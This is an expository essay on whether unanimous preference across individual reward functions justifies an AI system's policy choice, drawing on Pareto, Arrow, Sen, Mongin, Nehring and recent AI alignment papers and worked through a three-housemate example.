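# Unanimity across individual reward functions as a guide to collective AI decisions

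## Policies, reward functions and the unanimity test

According to the Pareto principle, if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the first option is better for the group. The principle is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and economists have long used it to judge taxes, markets and public works. In the past decade, artificial intelligence researchers have taken it up too, because an AI system often acts for several people at once. A domestic robot may have two owners who want different things from it, and a language model is trained on the judgments of many people who disagree about what counts as a good answer. The designers of such a system can build a numerical model of each person's preferences, called a reward function, and compare two ways of behaving, A and B, under each one. If A scores higher than B under the reward function of every person the choice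 affects, is the system justified in choosing A?

Most people's first answer is yes. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, remarked that philosophers had rarely criticised the principle, and he thought economists had not really defended it either. Whether that first answer is right depends on what the numbers measure and on how strong a sense of "justified" is intended.

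### Policies and returns

A policy is a rule that tells the AI system what to do in each situation it may meet. Researchers usually work inside a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may come next. A policy π then gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, keep the states, actions and probabilities the same for everyone and give each person i a separate reward function Rᵢ, which scores each action in each state. Person i's expected return from a policy is the total reward it earns on average:

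Jᵢ(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The expectation E averages over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ gives less weight to later rewards, and the factor 1 − γ only sets the scale. Person i prefers policy π to policy π′ exactly when Jᵢ(π) > Jᵢ(π′). The unanimity test checks whether this inequality holds for every person.

Because expected return is an average over possible futures, a policy with a high expected return for Ana can still end badly for her. In the model, everyone also has the same beliefs about what each action leads to, which is seldom true of real people.

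Mongin sets out several versions of the Pareto principle, which differ in strength. Under the weak form, if everyone strictly prefers A to B, then A ranks above B for the group. The strong form also covers ties, and it has two parts. Under the indifference part, if everyone is indifferent between A and B, the group must rank them equally. Under the strict part, if nobody prefers B and at least one person prefers A, then A ranks higher. The unanimity test corresponds to the weak form because it requires a higher return for every person.

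Pareto indifference is quite demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, it excludes every fact about the options that does not affect how individuals fare. If two policies give everyone identical returns but one involves lying to the neighbours, Pareto indifference ranks them equal. The lie would count against a policy only if it lowered somebody's return. This is part of welfarism, the view that outcomes should be judged only by how well off each person is in them.

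The strict part of the test is worded in two ways. Many writers put it as "better for someone and worse for no one", others as "better for someone and at least as good for everyone else". The two are equivalent for numerical returns, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Hedden points out in *Parity and Pareto* that they differ when one option is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as another for a person, and that the "worse for no one" version then ranks options in a circle. A reward function rules out such cases because it puts every option on one scale, even if the person's own preferences are incomplete.

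### Three people, four policies

Ana, Ben and Chen share a house and an AI system that runs it. The system does the shopping, sets the heating and spends the common budget. Its current way of doing so is the default policy π0, which continues if nobody adopts anything else. The designers have three alternatives, with these expected returns:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chen | Does everyone prefer it to π0? | Pareto optimal among the four? |
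|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (default) | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | no |
| π1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| π2 | 9 | 3 | 2.5 | yes | yes |
| π3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | no | yes |

The table is safest to read down each column. Ana's 9 may not be more than Chen's 2.5 in any real sense, because we can rescale a person's rewards without changing which policies that person prefers.

Both π1 and π2 pass the unanimity test against π0, but there is no unanimity between the two, since Ana prefers π2, Chen prefers π1, and Ben is indifferent. If Chen's return under π2 were 3 instead of 2.5, the strong form of the principle would rank π2 above π1 because of Ana's preference alone, while the weak form would still leave them unranked.

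Calling two policies "unranked" means that the principle yields no comparison between them, not that they are tied. Ana's loss keeps π3 from ranking above π0, and the gains to Ben and Chen keep π0 from ranking above π3. π3 and π1 are unranked for the same reason. If both pairs were ties, π0 and π1 would each be as good as π3 and therefore as good as each other, but all three people prefer π1 to π0.

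A Pareto improvement is a change from a stated starting point that is better for someone and worse for no one. It is a relation between two policies, and the moves from π0 to π1 and from π0 to π2 are both examples. Pareto optimality is a property of a single policy, relative to a set of options. A policy is Pareto optimal if no option in the set is a Pareto improvement on it. Three of the four policies here are Pareto optimal. One treats everyone alike, another gives Ana nearly all the gains, and π3 makes Ana worse off than she is today. π3 is therefore not a Pareto improvement on π0, but it is Pareto optimal because no other policy gives Ben or Chen as much as 8, so any move away from it would make them both worse off.

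People often confuse the two ideas, but a policy can be Pareto optimal without everyone gaining from it. π3 is Pareto optimal, but that gives Ana no reason to accept it.

Optimality also depends on what else is on the menu, and improvement does not. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, assumes that a machine can draw a random number at the start and then follow one of two policies for good. If the household system tosses a fair coin between π2 and π3, the expected returns are 5 for Ana, 5.5 for Ben and 5.25 for Chen. All three prefer that to π1, which therefore stops being Pareto optimal as soon as coin tosses are allowed. It remains exactly as much of an improvement on π0 as before. (Whether the three should want their household run on a coin toss is another matter.)

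Critch showed for two players that, when policies can be mixed in this way, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their expected returns, with non-negative weights. He notes that his results extend to more players. Pareto optimality does not determine the weights. In the house example, π2 ranks first if most of the weight goes to Ana, and π3 ranks first if most of it goes to Ben and Chen. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* discusses the view, common among economists, that Pareto optimality is necessary but not sufficient for a good policy. Of the original four policies, that requirement eliminates only π0.

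### What a reward function stands for

So far the numbers have meant only that higher is preferred. In practice, a reward function may represent what a person wants, what is good for them, or what they judge best overall.

Suppose Ben smokes. A reward function fitted to his shopping requests will favour a policy that keeps cigarettes in the house. One that tracks his health will favour a policy that quietly stops buying them. One that captures his considered view of how the house should run might give weight to Chen's asthma and a fair split of the budget, even if that leaves Ben somewhat worse off. All three are reward functions for Ben, but they can rank the same two policies differently.

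Mongin gives the example of a smoker who prefers to go on smoking even if stopping would on the whole be better for him. He concludes that a Pareto improvement, defined by preferences, need not improve anyone's welfare. He was arguing against a habit in his own field. In 1957 the welfare economist Graaff had defined a person's "welfare map" as identical with the person's "preference map". By contrast, Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, reports that Pareto distinguished "ophelimity", a thing's capacity to satisfy a desire, from "utility", its capacity to benefit someone objectively, and that his economic optimum concerned only ophelimity.

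According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, instead separated a person's "tastes" in private consumption from "values" directed at society as a whole, and let preferences depend on both.

The meaning of a unanimous verdict depends on what the reward functions represent. If they record wants, unanimity shows that each person gets more of what they want, but Mongin doubts that this carries much weight by itself. A taste for books gives nobody a claim on the library budget, even if everyone shares it. If the functions record welfare, unanimity shows that everyone is better off, which he thinks should be taken very seriously, though as a separate principle. If they record overall judgements, unanimity is agreement among judges. Ana's number may then already include her concern for Chen, in which case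 three high scores are not three separate gains.

AI researchers rarely specify which of these they mean. Alamdari and colleagues allow a reward function to incorporate "values, priorities or subjective beliefs". Developers usually train language models by having people pick the better of two responses, but these choices do not show whether people were considering their own taste, the user's interest or the public good.

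### From Pareto to machine learning

According to Mornati, Pareto tried in an 1894 article to prove that free competition maximises a society's total ophelimity, which he calculated by adding up the ophelimities of individuals. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that ophelimity cannot be added across people. Pareto then revised the proof to use unanimity. If a small change in production raises everyone's ophelimity, society should go further with it, and if it lowers everyone's, society should reverse it. If some people gain and others lose, their ophelimities cannot be compared, but he could still express each gain or loss as a quantity of one reference good, a unit that is the same for everyone.

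Pareto's *Manual* of 1906 contains the definition that later writers cite. *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (Ehrgott, 2012) reproduces a translation, in which the members of a group enjoy maximum ophelimity when no small move could raise everyone's ophelimity or lower everyone's. Ehrgott traces the phrase "Pareto optimum" to a 1950 book by the economist Ian Little.

In the 1930s John Hicks, Nicholas Kaldor and others tried to rebuild welfare economics without comparing one person's gain with another's, and were left with only the Pareto principle. It could not rank most public policies, because most of them hurt somebody. Arrow nevertheless made respect for unanimous strict preference one of the conditions in his impossibility theorem, and thought it debatable only under "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". In 1955 John Harsanyi used respect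 for individual preferences to argue that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

AI research came late to collective decisions because, as Alamdari and colleagues recall, early work on alignment had a machine learn desirable behaviour from a single teacher. Critch asked what happens when a machine serves two parties, with examples ranging from a couple with a domestic robot to two nations deciding whether to deploy a very powerful system together. He worried that if the parties cannot agree on a policy that both find attractive, each may build a separate system and compete.

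Language models then made the many-person case the usual one. Developers collect comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model to all of them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that when those people really disagree, this fitting is a form of preference aggregation. They expect perfect unanimity to be rare, but study it because a method that overrides a unanimous preference ignores "the strongest possible consensus signal", which no standard voting rule does.

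In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) urged alignment researchers to borrow from voting theory. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to every stage of development, including the decision whether to build a system. In November 2026, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* reported that some common training methods fail Pareto optimality.

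### Three claims about unanimity

Someone who appeals to unanimity on behalf of an AI system may be claiming quite different things.

The strongest claim is that a unanimous preference for A over B is enough to justify the system in choosing A over B. Arrow's condition has this form, since it requires the group ranking to follow any unanimous strict preference, whatever else is true of the options. The claim justifies leaving π0, because everyone prefers both π1 and π2 to it, but it doesn't help the system choose between π1 and π2. The result also depends on whom the table includes. Three housemates can agree on a policy that keeps the whole street awake, but Bachmann and colleagues count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, which would include the neighbours.

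A more modest claim is that unanimity is a reason that can be outweighed. Everyone's preference for π2 over π0 then counts in favour of π2, but other facts may count against it, such as that it breaks a promise or that Ana takes most of the benefit when π1 was available. Amartya Sen doubted the bolder claim on such grounds. Under the Pareto principle, rights, equality and people's motives matter only so far as they show up in preferences, and he argued that this restriction may be too strong even where preferences coincide. Mongin's position is more radical than the modest claim, because he denies that a shared preference is any reason until we know why people hold it.

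The remaining claim is that unanimity is necessary, meaning that the system must not act without it. This gives each person a veto. Ana can then block π3, although it lowers her reward by only 1 and raises Ben's and Chen's by 6 each. Neither the necessity nor the sufficiency of unanimity implies the other. An economist may think that universal agreement is enough to justify a policy and still be willing to tax Ana for the benefit of the other two. A defender of individual rights may require everyone's consent without thinking that consent makes a policy right.

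In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow (1950) saw no reason to permit only changes that leave no one worse off than in the initial situation, unless one is prepared to sanctify the status quo on ethical grounds. In the house example, the effect of a veto depends on which policy is already in force. Ana's veto keeps π3 out if π0 is in force. But if π3 is already in force, Ben and Chen can veto every alternative in the table, including π0, and Ana stays at 1.

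## What a shared preference gives a reason to do

If Ana, Ben and Chen all prefer π1 to the way their household runs now, the system's designers still need another premise to conclude what the system should do. People who defend unanimity usually have one of three in mind: the change makes everyone better off, everyone has in effect agreed to it, or people are entitled to judge their own lives. It is easy to shift from one to another. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, called the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects people's preferences with the general good. In his view, a theory can connect people's preferences with what should come about, as democracy does, or each person's good with the general good.

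### Everyone is better off

Mongin treated the welfare ground as a separate principle, "compatible welfare". Under this principle, if one option gives every member of society more welfare than another, the observer should choose it. The observer is whoever ranks the options for the group, which in the AI case is the system or its designers. Applying the principle requires reward functions that record welfare. Functions fitted to what people buy, click on or ask for are unsuitable, as the example of Ben's cigarettes showed.

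*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also takes from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum the point that people adapt what they want to what they can get. Suppose Chen grew up in cold houses and has stopped minding them. A policy that turns down the heating and spends the savings on better food may earn a higher return under Chen's reward function while making Chen's asthma worse. Designers could try to estimate what Chen would want with better information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this would only partly solve the problem. It corrects mistakes, but sometimes a person's values themselves change, through drift, choice or an oppressive environment. The new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones, and more information does not show which set the system should serve.

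When the reward functions track welfare, their agreement gives the system a strong reason to prefer π1 to π0, and that reason does not depend on anyone's permission. But it doesn't account for anything else that matters besides welfare.

### Everyone has agreed

If all the members of a group have decided on something together, it is hard to see which of them could complain. Political theorists who discuss the Pareto principle often have this idea of popular sovereignty in mind, but Mongin objected that deciding and preferring are different things. If all the electors vote for candidate X, X is the legitimate president, even if some of them voted tactically and some like X least of all the candidates. And if everybody prefers X but nobody has held an election, X is not president.

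No reading of a reward function closes this gap, because consent is something people do. A function that recorded Ana's overall judgement would come closest, since it might predict how she would vote. But consider how an AI system usually gets its numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the standard assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability that a person makes a choice c is

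P(c) ∝ exp( β · E[U(c)] )

Here U is the person's utility function and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect optimisation. A learning program infers a U that would explain the choices it observes, so Ana's shopping becomes evidence about which household policy she prefers. But no one has proposed π1 to her, and she has had no chance to refuse it or ask for better terms.

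The inference can also go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations is not enough to distinguish someone who pursues her preferences imperfectly from someone who acts against them. The main problem, though, is that even an accurate inference is not permission, as when a neighbour takes your car without asking because he is rightly sure you would have said yes.

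*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea of a contract that self-interested people enter freely, without deception, manipulation or coercion, because each expects to do better than under their best outside option. Real negotiation is slow and expensive, so the paper proposes cheaper substitutes for AI systems to use. In "virtual bargaining", the system simulates the negotiation by modelling what each party would bring to it and working out the deal they would reach. One way to define the ideal deal is to multiply everyone's gains over a non-cooperative baseline and pick the arrangement with the largest product.

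In the house example, with π0 as the baseline, π1 gives gains of 1, 1 and 1, whose product is 1. π2 gives gains of 7, 1 and 0.5, whose product is 3.5. π3 is excluded because Ana would lose by it. Of the original four policies, the system would therefore choose π2 as the policy the housemates "would agree" to. In a real negotiation, Chen, who prefers π1, could hold out for it or demand some of Ana's gains. A simulated Chen can hold out only in the ways the modeller has provided for, and the real Chen may never learn that there was a negotiation.

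Levine and colleagues reserve actual bargaining for cases that need it, particularly new situations with many parties. Simulation is also useful because a system can't practically consult everyone about routine decisions such as grocery orders. A good estimate of what people would accept is evidence that the system could later defend its choice to them, which is a reason for the choice but lacks the authority of consent.

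### Judging one's own life

Suppose all three housemates prefer a menu that their doctor would strongly disapprove of. Concern for their welfare counts against the menu, and they have made no agreement to follow it, yet it seems high-handed for the system to overrule them. This objection to paternalism requires reward functions that record what each person, on reflection, wants for their own life.

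Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, gives two defences of unanimity along these lines. The "pluralist" defence denies that disagreement shows anyone to be irrational, so disagreement by itself gives an outsider no licence to correct people. The "liberal" defence allows that they may be wrong and holds that in matters of self-interest they have a right to make mistakes. (How far that right extends to gambling with one's own prospects is a harder matter.)

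Both defences depend on whose affairs the decision concerns. If two partners decline to invest their own money, their refusal settles the matter. Nehring also considers the same two people as trustees of a fund for a child. They now have no legitimate stake, and their opinions serve only as information for reaching the best-justified decision. They are also not free to make mistakes with the child's money. He concludes that the Pareto principle is strong when people share an interest in the outcome and weak when they share responsibility for it.

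Many of the people whose judgments shape AI systems are closer to the trustees. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, the annotators who compare a language model's answers are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than reporting what they would enjoy as users. If they all choose the same answer, that may be good evidence about the answer, but it isn't a decision about their own lives that an outsider has to respect.

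### Mongin's argument from reasons

Each of these grounds adds something to the bare preference. Mongin turned that observation into a general argument, which he wrote in 1997 and which *Economics and Philosophy* published almost twenty years later. He assumed that people are rational and can state their reasons. The argument runs as follows:

1. An observer who ranks A above B for the group must have reasons for doing so.
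2. The fact that individuals prefer A to B is not, taken by itself, such a reason.
3. The Pareto principle is individualistic, so the observer may draw only on people's preferences and on their reasons for them.
4. The observer's reasons must therefore come from the individuals' reasons.
5. If those reasons conflict, the observer needs some further principle to decide between them, and step 3 rules that out.

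Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. It does not require the observer to choose A, but it is not a reason to choose B either.

Mongin's best-known illustration concerns a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-modernising neighbour. In one version, the inhabitants disagree about what the bridge will do. In another, which is the cleaner test here, they all know that it will end the traditional way of life and bring the poor more convenience. The cynics want to be rid of the old ways but would rather the poor stayed as they are, because better-off people make more political demands. The sentimentalists want to help the poor and would keep the old ways if they could. Each group cares more about the effect it likes than the one it dislikes, so everybody supports the bridge. Mongin thought the observer should not endorse the project on the basis of that support.

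To test the argument, suppose the cynics score the loss of tradition at +3 and the added convenience at −1, while the sentimentalists score them at −1 and +3. Each group's total is +2. An observer who fully adopts either group's outlook will build the bridge. So will an observer who averages the two groups' scores, whatever weight each group gets, as long as the weights are the same for both effects. The conflict of reasons doesn't change either observer's decision.

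The conflict matters if the observer may combine values from different outlooks. Someone who mourns the old way of life, as the sentimentalists do, and fears the demands of the poor, as the cynics do, scores both effects at −1 and rejects the bridge. Each of these values is held by some inhabitant, and the unanimous support for the bridge does not refute the combination. Mongin wrote that an observer who endorses the bridge must have adopted one of the two systems of reasons. But if those two were the only candidates, the observer could build the bridge without knowing which was right. The argument therefore needs the possibility that both groups are wrong overall, in a way that makes the bridge a mistake. In moral and political questions, that is a real possibility.

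Step 2 is also open to challenge. If Ana wants her room painted blue, that seems a reason to paint it blue, and nobody needs to examine her motives first. Mongin says that tastes compel nothing and are "just one consideration to be balanced against others". But such a consideration is still a modest reason, and if everyone shares the taste and nothing weighs against it, it should decide the matter. His argument is stronger against the claim that unanimity is always enough than against the claim that it counts for something.

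Conflicting reasons for a trade can be harmless. Ben sells Ana a bicycle because he hates cycling, and she buys it because she loves cycling. The sale is good for both of them because they disagree. Mongin could answer that the gain in welfare, not the shared preference, justifies the sale. That seems right, and it means that the observer often needs to know only how each person fares, not whose view of bicycles is correct.

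### When the reasons are what the decision is about

The argument is more persuasive where a decision is supposed to rest on reasons. In Nehring's example, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires damages if and only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and thereby caused the harm.

| | Duty? | Negligence? | Causation? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
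| Judge I | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge II | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge III | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority on each question | yes | yes | yes | yes, by the legal rule |

All three judges would deny damages because each believes a different condition fails. But a majority finds that each condition holds, so the law requires an award. Nehring assumes that the judges know one another's opinions, so hidden information can't explain the reversal.

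The panel could avoid this particular clash by requiring more than a two-thirds majority on each question, but that does not work in general. Suppose a panel must say yes whenever at least two of four independent conditions hold, and settles each one separately. Nehring proved that every such procedure that does not make one member a dictator will overturn a unanimous verdict for some pattern of opinions. *How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle* (Sher, 2020) extends the point beyond courts. When people form their preferences by combining several criteria, an observer who considers those criteria directly will naturally end up violating the Pareto principle.

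Nehring argues that a panel with shared responsibility may sometimes overrule its members' unanimous conclusion, especially when the conditions are independent of one another and all the relevant evidence bears on them. This is defensible but uncomfortable, because the defendant would have to pay damages that no judge on the panel believes he owes. In a business or a household, the members bear the consequences themselves. Nehring's slogan for such cases is "no need for legitimation without contestation", and it would be perverse to impose an outcome that every member rejects just because their reasons, added up separately, favour it.

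A further reply to Mongin comes from politics, where people often seek agreement on what to do and deliberately leave their reasons out of it. Few coalitions would act if their members first had to agree on why. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein 1995) describes how participants in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein regards this as a source of social stability and a way for people with different outlooks to show one another respect.

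The reply is good, but it helps the unanimity test less than it might seem to. Sunstein's participants share a low-level explanation as well as a result, while the cynics and the sentimentalists disagree even about whether losing the old way of life is bad. The respect he has in mind also comes from people dealing with one another. When two reward functions happen to favour the same policy, nobody has compromised. If the cynics and the sentimentalists met, heard each other out and agreed to build the bridge anyway, the observer would have a reason to respect the outcome that the matching scores did not provide.

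### Norms for a role in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more broadly that preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things but a poor substitute for them. The approach they criticise often relies on Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities, which assumes that unanimous preferences should be respected. They ask what kind of preference is supposed to be unanimous. In their example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Even if every user said yes, that would show only what they would enjoy. They might still judge, all things considered, that the model should not generate the stories. Whatever users judge, the writers of the stories may have a claim, and Zhi-Xuan and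 colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

They accept reward functions for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost and a single score can represent what they want well enough. A single score is not enough for a system that assists someone across many contexts over a long period. They propose aligning each system with norms that suit its social role and that the people concerned negotiate. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit uncertainty about what its user values, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and refuse to harm others directly.

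On this view, the agreement that matters is about the standards by which a system chooses, and those standards should be ones that nobody can reasonably reject. A unanimous preference for a policy is then not sufficient reason to adopt it, because the assistant's role may rule out what all its users want. Nor is unanimity necessary, because if the housemates have agreed that the system will split the budget evenly, it may do so even in a week when Ben would rather it didn't.

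People may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that norms are easier to agree on than a common scale for ranking all consequences, and that parties whose systems barely affect anyone else can run separate ones. Both points are plausible, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow hypothetical agreement to substitute for actual agreement where it is missing, which raises the problem with simulated consent again. Levine and colleagues, who develop this contractual approach, measure mutual benefit by people's preferences or welfare by default, though they say that other measures could be used. With that default, the simulation can reintroduce the preferences that role norms were meant to replace.

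Zhi-Xuan and colleagues end by insisting that society first make sure "that a 'we' exists to endorse" the standards. The unanimity test also depends on a "we", but it cannot determine who belongs to it.

### Unanimous among whom?

In the original table, Ana's objection stops π3 from passing the test. If the designers leave her out, π3 passes without any change in preferences, and Ben and Chen both prefer it to every other policy on the list. Designers can create unanimity by removing people but not by adding them, so anyone who wants a unanimous result has a motive to keep the group small.

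*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines this motive in detail. A system that follows society's values depends on decisions about standing (who counts), measurement (how the system finds out what they value) and aggregation (how it combines the results). Designers cannot settle these by consulting society's combined values, because those values depend on the decisions. They can choose a reasonable definition of who counts for a bad reason, such as that it favours their friends.

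Outsiders can interfere as well. In Baum's most extreme case, one country builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of everyone alive, and a rival country kills the builders' population so that only the rival's values remain. The system would still be following its rule correctly when it served the rival. Less violent methods include telling political opponents the wrong day to vote. Baum also argues that past killing already biases such systems. He suggests that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, society's combined values might give more weight to nonhumans and future generations.

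If AI systems gain standing, somebody could copy one many times over to dominate a majority vote. This would not work under a unanimity rule, where a thousand identical copies have no more effect than one. But a single objector can block a change under unanimity, so planting one is as effective as making many copies is under majority rule. Baum concludes that judging which manipulations are acceptable requires an ethical standard from outside the aggregate.

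The three grounds for unanimity differ on who belongs to the group. Suppose the housemates have a cat, and all three prefer a policy that saves money on the vet and on damp-proofing. The cat will be worse off, and so will whoever rents the house in ten years. On the welfare ground, both must count, however hard it is to estimate their reward functions. On the consent ground, neither can take part, so the agreement binds only the housemates. The third ground, respect for people's judgement about their own lives, does not cover the case, because the health of the cat and the future tenant is not part of Ana's, Ben's or Chen's life. If the designers defend the policy by saying that it makes everyone better off, they cannot limit "everyone" to the three people who were able to state a preference.

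## What unanimity avoids by not comparing people

Once the designers have settled who belongs to the group, they need to know only which of two policies has the higher expected return for each member to apply the unanimity test. They don't have to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Most other ways of choosing a policy require this, so they depend on how much a unit of one person's reward is worth in units of another's. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether that question has an answer.

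### Rescaling one person's rewards

Suppose the designers replace Ana's reward function R with aR + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Her expected return from each policy changes from J to aJ + b, so the gap between policies A and B changes from J(A) − J(B) to a(J(A) − J(B)). The gap keeps the same sign, so Ana's preference between the two policies stays the same. The designers could also do this to Ben's and Chen's reward functions, with a different a and b for each, without changing any result of the unanimity test.

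Other rules are less stable. The table below shows which of the four household policies each rule selects with the original returns, with Ana's returns multiplied by 10, and with 10 added to Ana's returns.

| Rule | Original returns | Ana's × 10 | Ana's + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | π3 | π2 | π3 |
| Highest return for the worst-off person | π1 | π3 | π3 |
| Largest product | π2 | π2 | π3 |
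| Unanimously preferred to π0 | π1 and π2 | π1 and π2 | π1 and π2 |

Under the original numbers, π3 has the largest sum, 17 against 14.5 for π2. Multiplying Ana's returns by 10 raises π2's sum to 95.5 but π3's only to 26. Adding 10 to Ana's return from every policy adds 10 to every sum, so the ranking by sum stays the same. The ranking by product stays the same under the multiplication but changes under the addition, so using the product requires a meaningful zero point. Ana's preferences are the same in all three columns, but the household could end up with any of three policies depending on how someone wrote down her returns.

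The test needs a scale for each person that handles risk correctly, though people don't need to share a scale. Squaring each of Ana's per-step rewards, for example, would keep their order but distort the averages, and she might appear to prefer a different gamble.

### Why learned rewards have no common scale

Designers can't simply measure everyone's rewards in the same units, because an AI system usually infers reward functions from what people do. As Alamdari and colleagues point out, a person's best policy stays the same when her rewards are doubled, so watching her follow it can't show whether the original or the doubled rewards are right.

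Richer data do not remove the difficulty. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited data of different kinds could reveal about a reward function, and showed that even complete knowledge of someone's preferences between gambles does not determine the scale of their rewards.

Noisy choices can reveal the scale of Ana's rewards, but only once somebody fixes a value for her reliability, β. Under Boltzmann rationality, how often she picks A over B depends on β multiplied by the gap between her total rewards from the two. If she picks A about 88 per cent of the time, β times the gap is 2, so the gap could be 2 with β at 1, or 0.2 with β at 10. Skalse and colleagues proved that, with β fixed, unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every transition that can occur.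 They warned that this result relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise.

That leaves the designers to choose β for each person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use one value for everybody and assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. They note that many repeated comparisons from a single user would then recover that user's utilities up to a shift. This is reasonable in a mathematical model, but using the same β for everybody already compares people. Suppose Ana answers the system's questions slowly and carefully, and Ben answers them while cooking. Her answers will be more consistent, so a system that uses one β for both will infer that she cares more.

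*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead assumes that everyone has the same underlying reward, with a personal scale factor that varies with context. A person with a positive factor is more likely to choose the better response, while someone with a factor of zero or below is treated as a non-expert or even an adversary. The same consistent answers are therefore interpreted as strong feeling in one model and competence in the other, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

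Refining the model of choice may help, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate one. Pooling people's answers adds another problem, since Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical comparison data and still differ in total welfare.

### What each kind of comparison permits

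Social choice theorists classify comparisons by which changes to the numbers would preserve the information they carry. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2022) gives formal definitions, four of which matter here.

| What the numbers mean | Changes that lose no information | What the designers can use |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | a separate increasing function for each person | who prefers what |
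| Cardinal, without comparison | a separate aᵢ and bᵢ for each person | ratios between one person's own gains |
| Comparable gains | the same a for everyone, a separate bᵢ for each | sums of gains and losses |
| Comparable levels | the same increasing function for everyone | who is worst off |

Being able to compare people's gains doesn't imply being able to compare their levels, or the reverse. If a unit of reward means the same for all three housemates, the designers can say that π3 lowers Ana's return by 1 and raises Ben's and Chen's by 6 each, and a rule that adds gains selects π3. They have to compare levels to say that Ana would be the worst-off person under π3. If they can, a rule that protects the worst-off selects π1, where the lowest return is 3.

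Arrow's theorem concerns the case with rankings only. Suppose there are at least two people and three options, and we want a rule that produces a complete and consistent group ranking whatever the individuals prefer. Arrow required the rule to meet three conditions:

- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on people's preferences between those two (independence).
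- Nobody is a dictator, whose ranking the group always adopts.

He proved that no rule meets all three.

Ana prefers π2 to π0 by a lot and π1 to π0 by a little, but a ranking doesn't show this difference in strength. A cardinal scale does. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even when each person has a cardinal scale, as long as nobody can compare one person's scale with another's.

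The reason is that independence lets a rule consider only two options at a time, and the size of the gap between two options means nothing on its own. Ana's returns from π0 and π1 are 2 and 3. Multiplying her scale by 99 and subtracting 197 turns them into 1 and 100. Both versions contain the same information about her, so only the order of the two options is meaningful. A third option would give the gap a meaning. Ana gains seven times as much in moving from π0 to π2 as from π0 to π1, and that ratio is the same on every version of her scale. But a rule that used the ratio to rank π0 against π1 would be using π2, which independence forbids.

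The unanimity test meets all of Arrow's conditions except the one requiring every pair of options to be ranked. It respects unanimous preferences, compares two options at a time, has no dictator, and uses only people's rankings. Arrow's theorem does not apply because the test leaves π1 and π2 unranked against each other, and π3 unranked against every other option. Whether these gaps are acceptable depends on how often people agree, and people in a house with one shared budget often won't.

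### Rough comparisons

Sen (1970) argued in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* that most of our judgements about people fall between comparing everyone exactly and comparing nobody. He asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer no without a formula for converting Nero's pleasure into anyone else's pain.

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes how Sen turned this intuition into a method. Give each person a weight wᵢ, and let W be the set of weights that we cannot rule out. Then A ranks above B if

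Σᵢ wᵢ · [Jᵢ(A) − Jᵢ(B)] > 0 for every set of weights in W.

If some of the weights favour A and others favour B, the two stay unranked.

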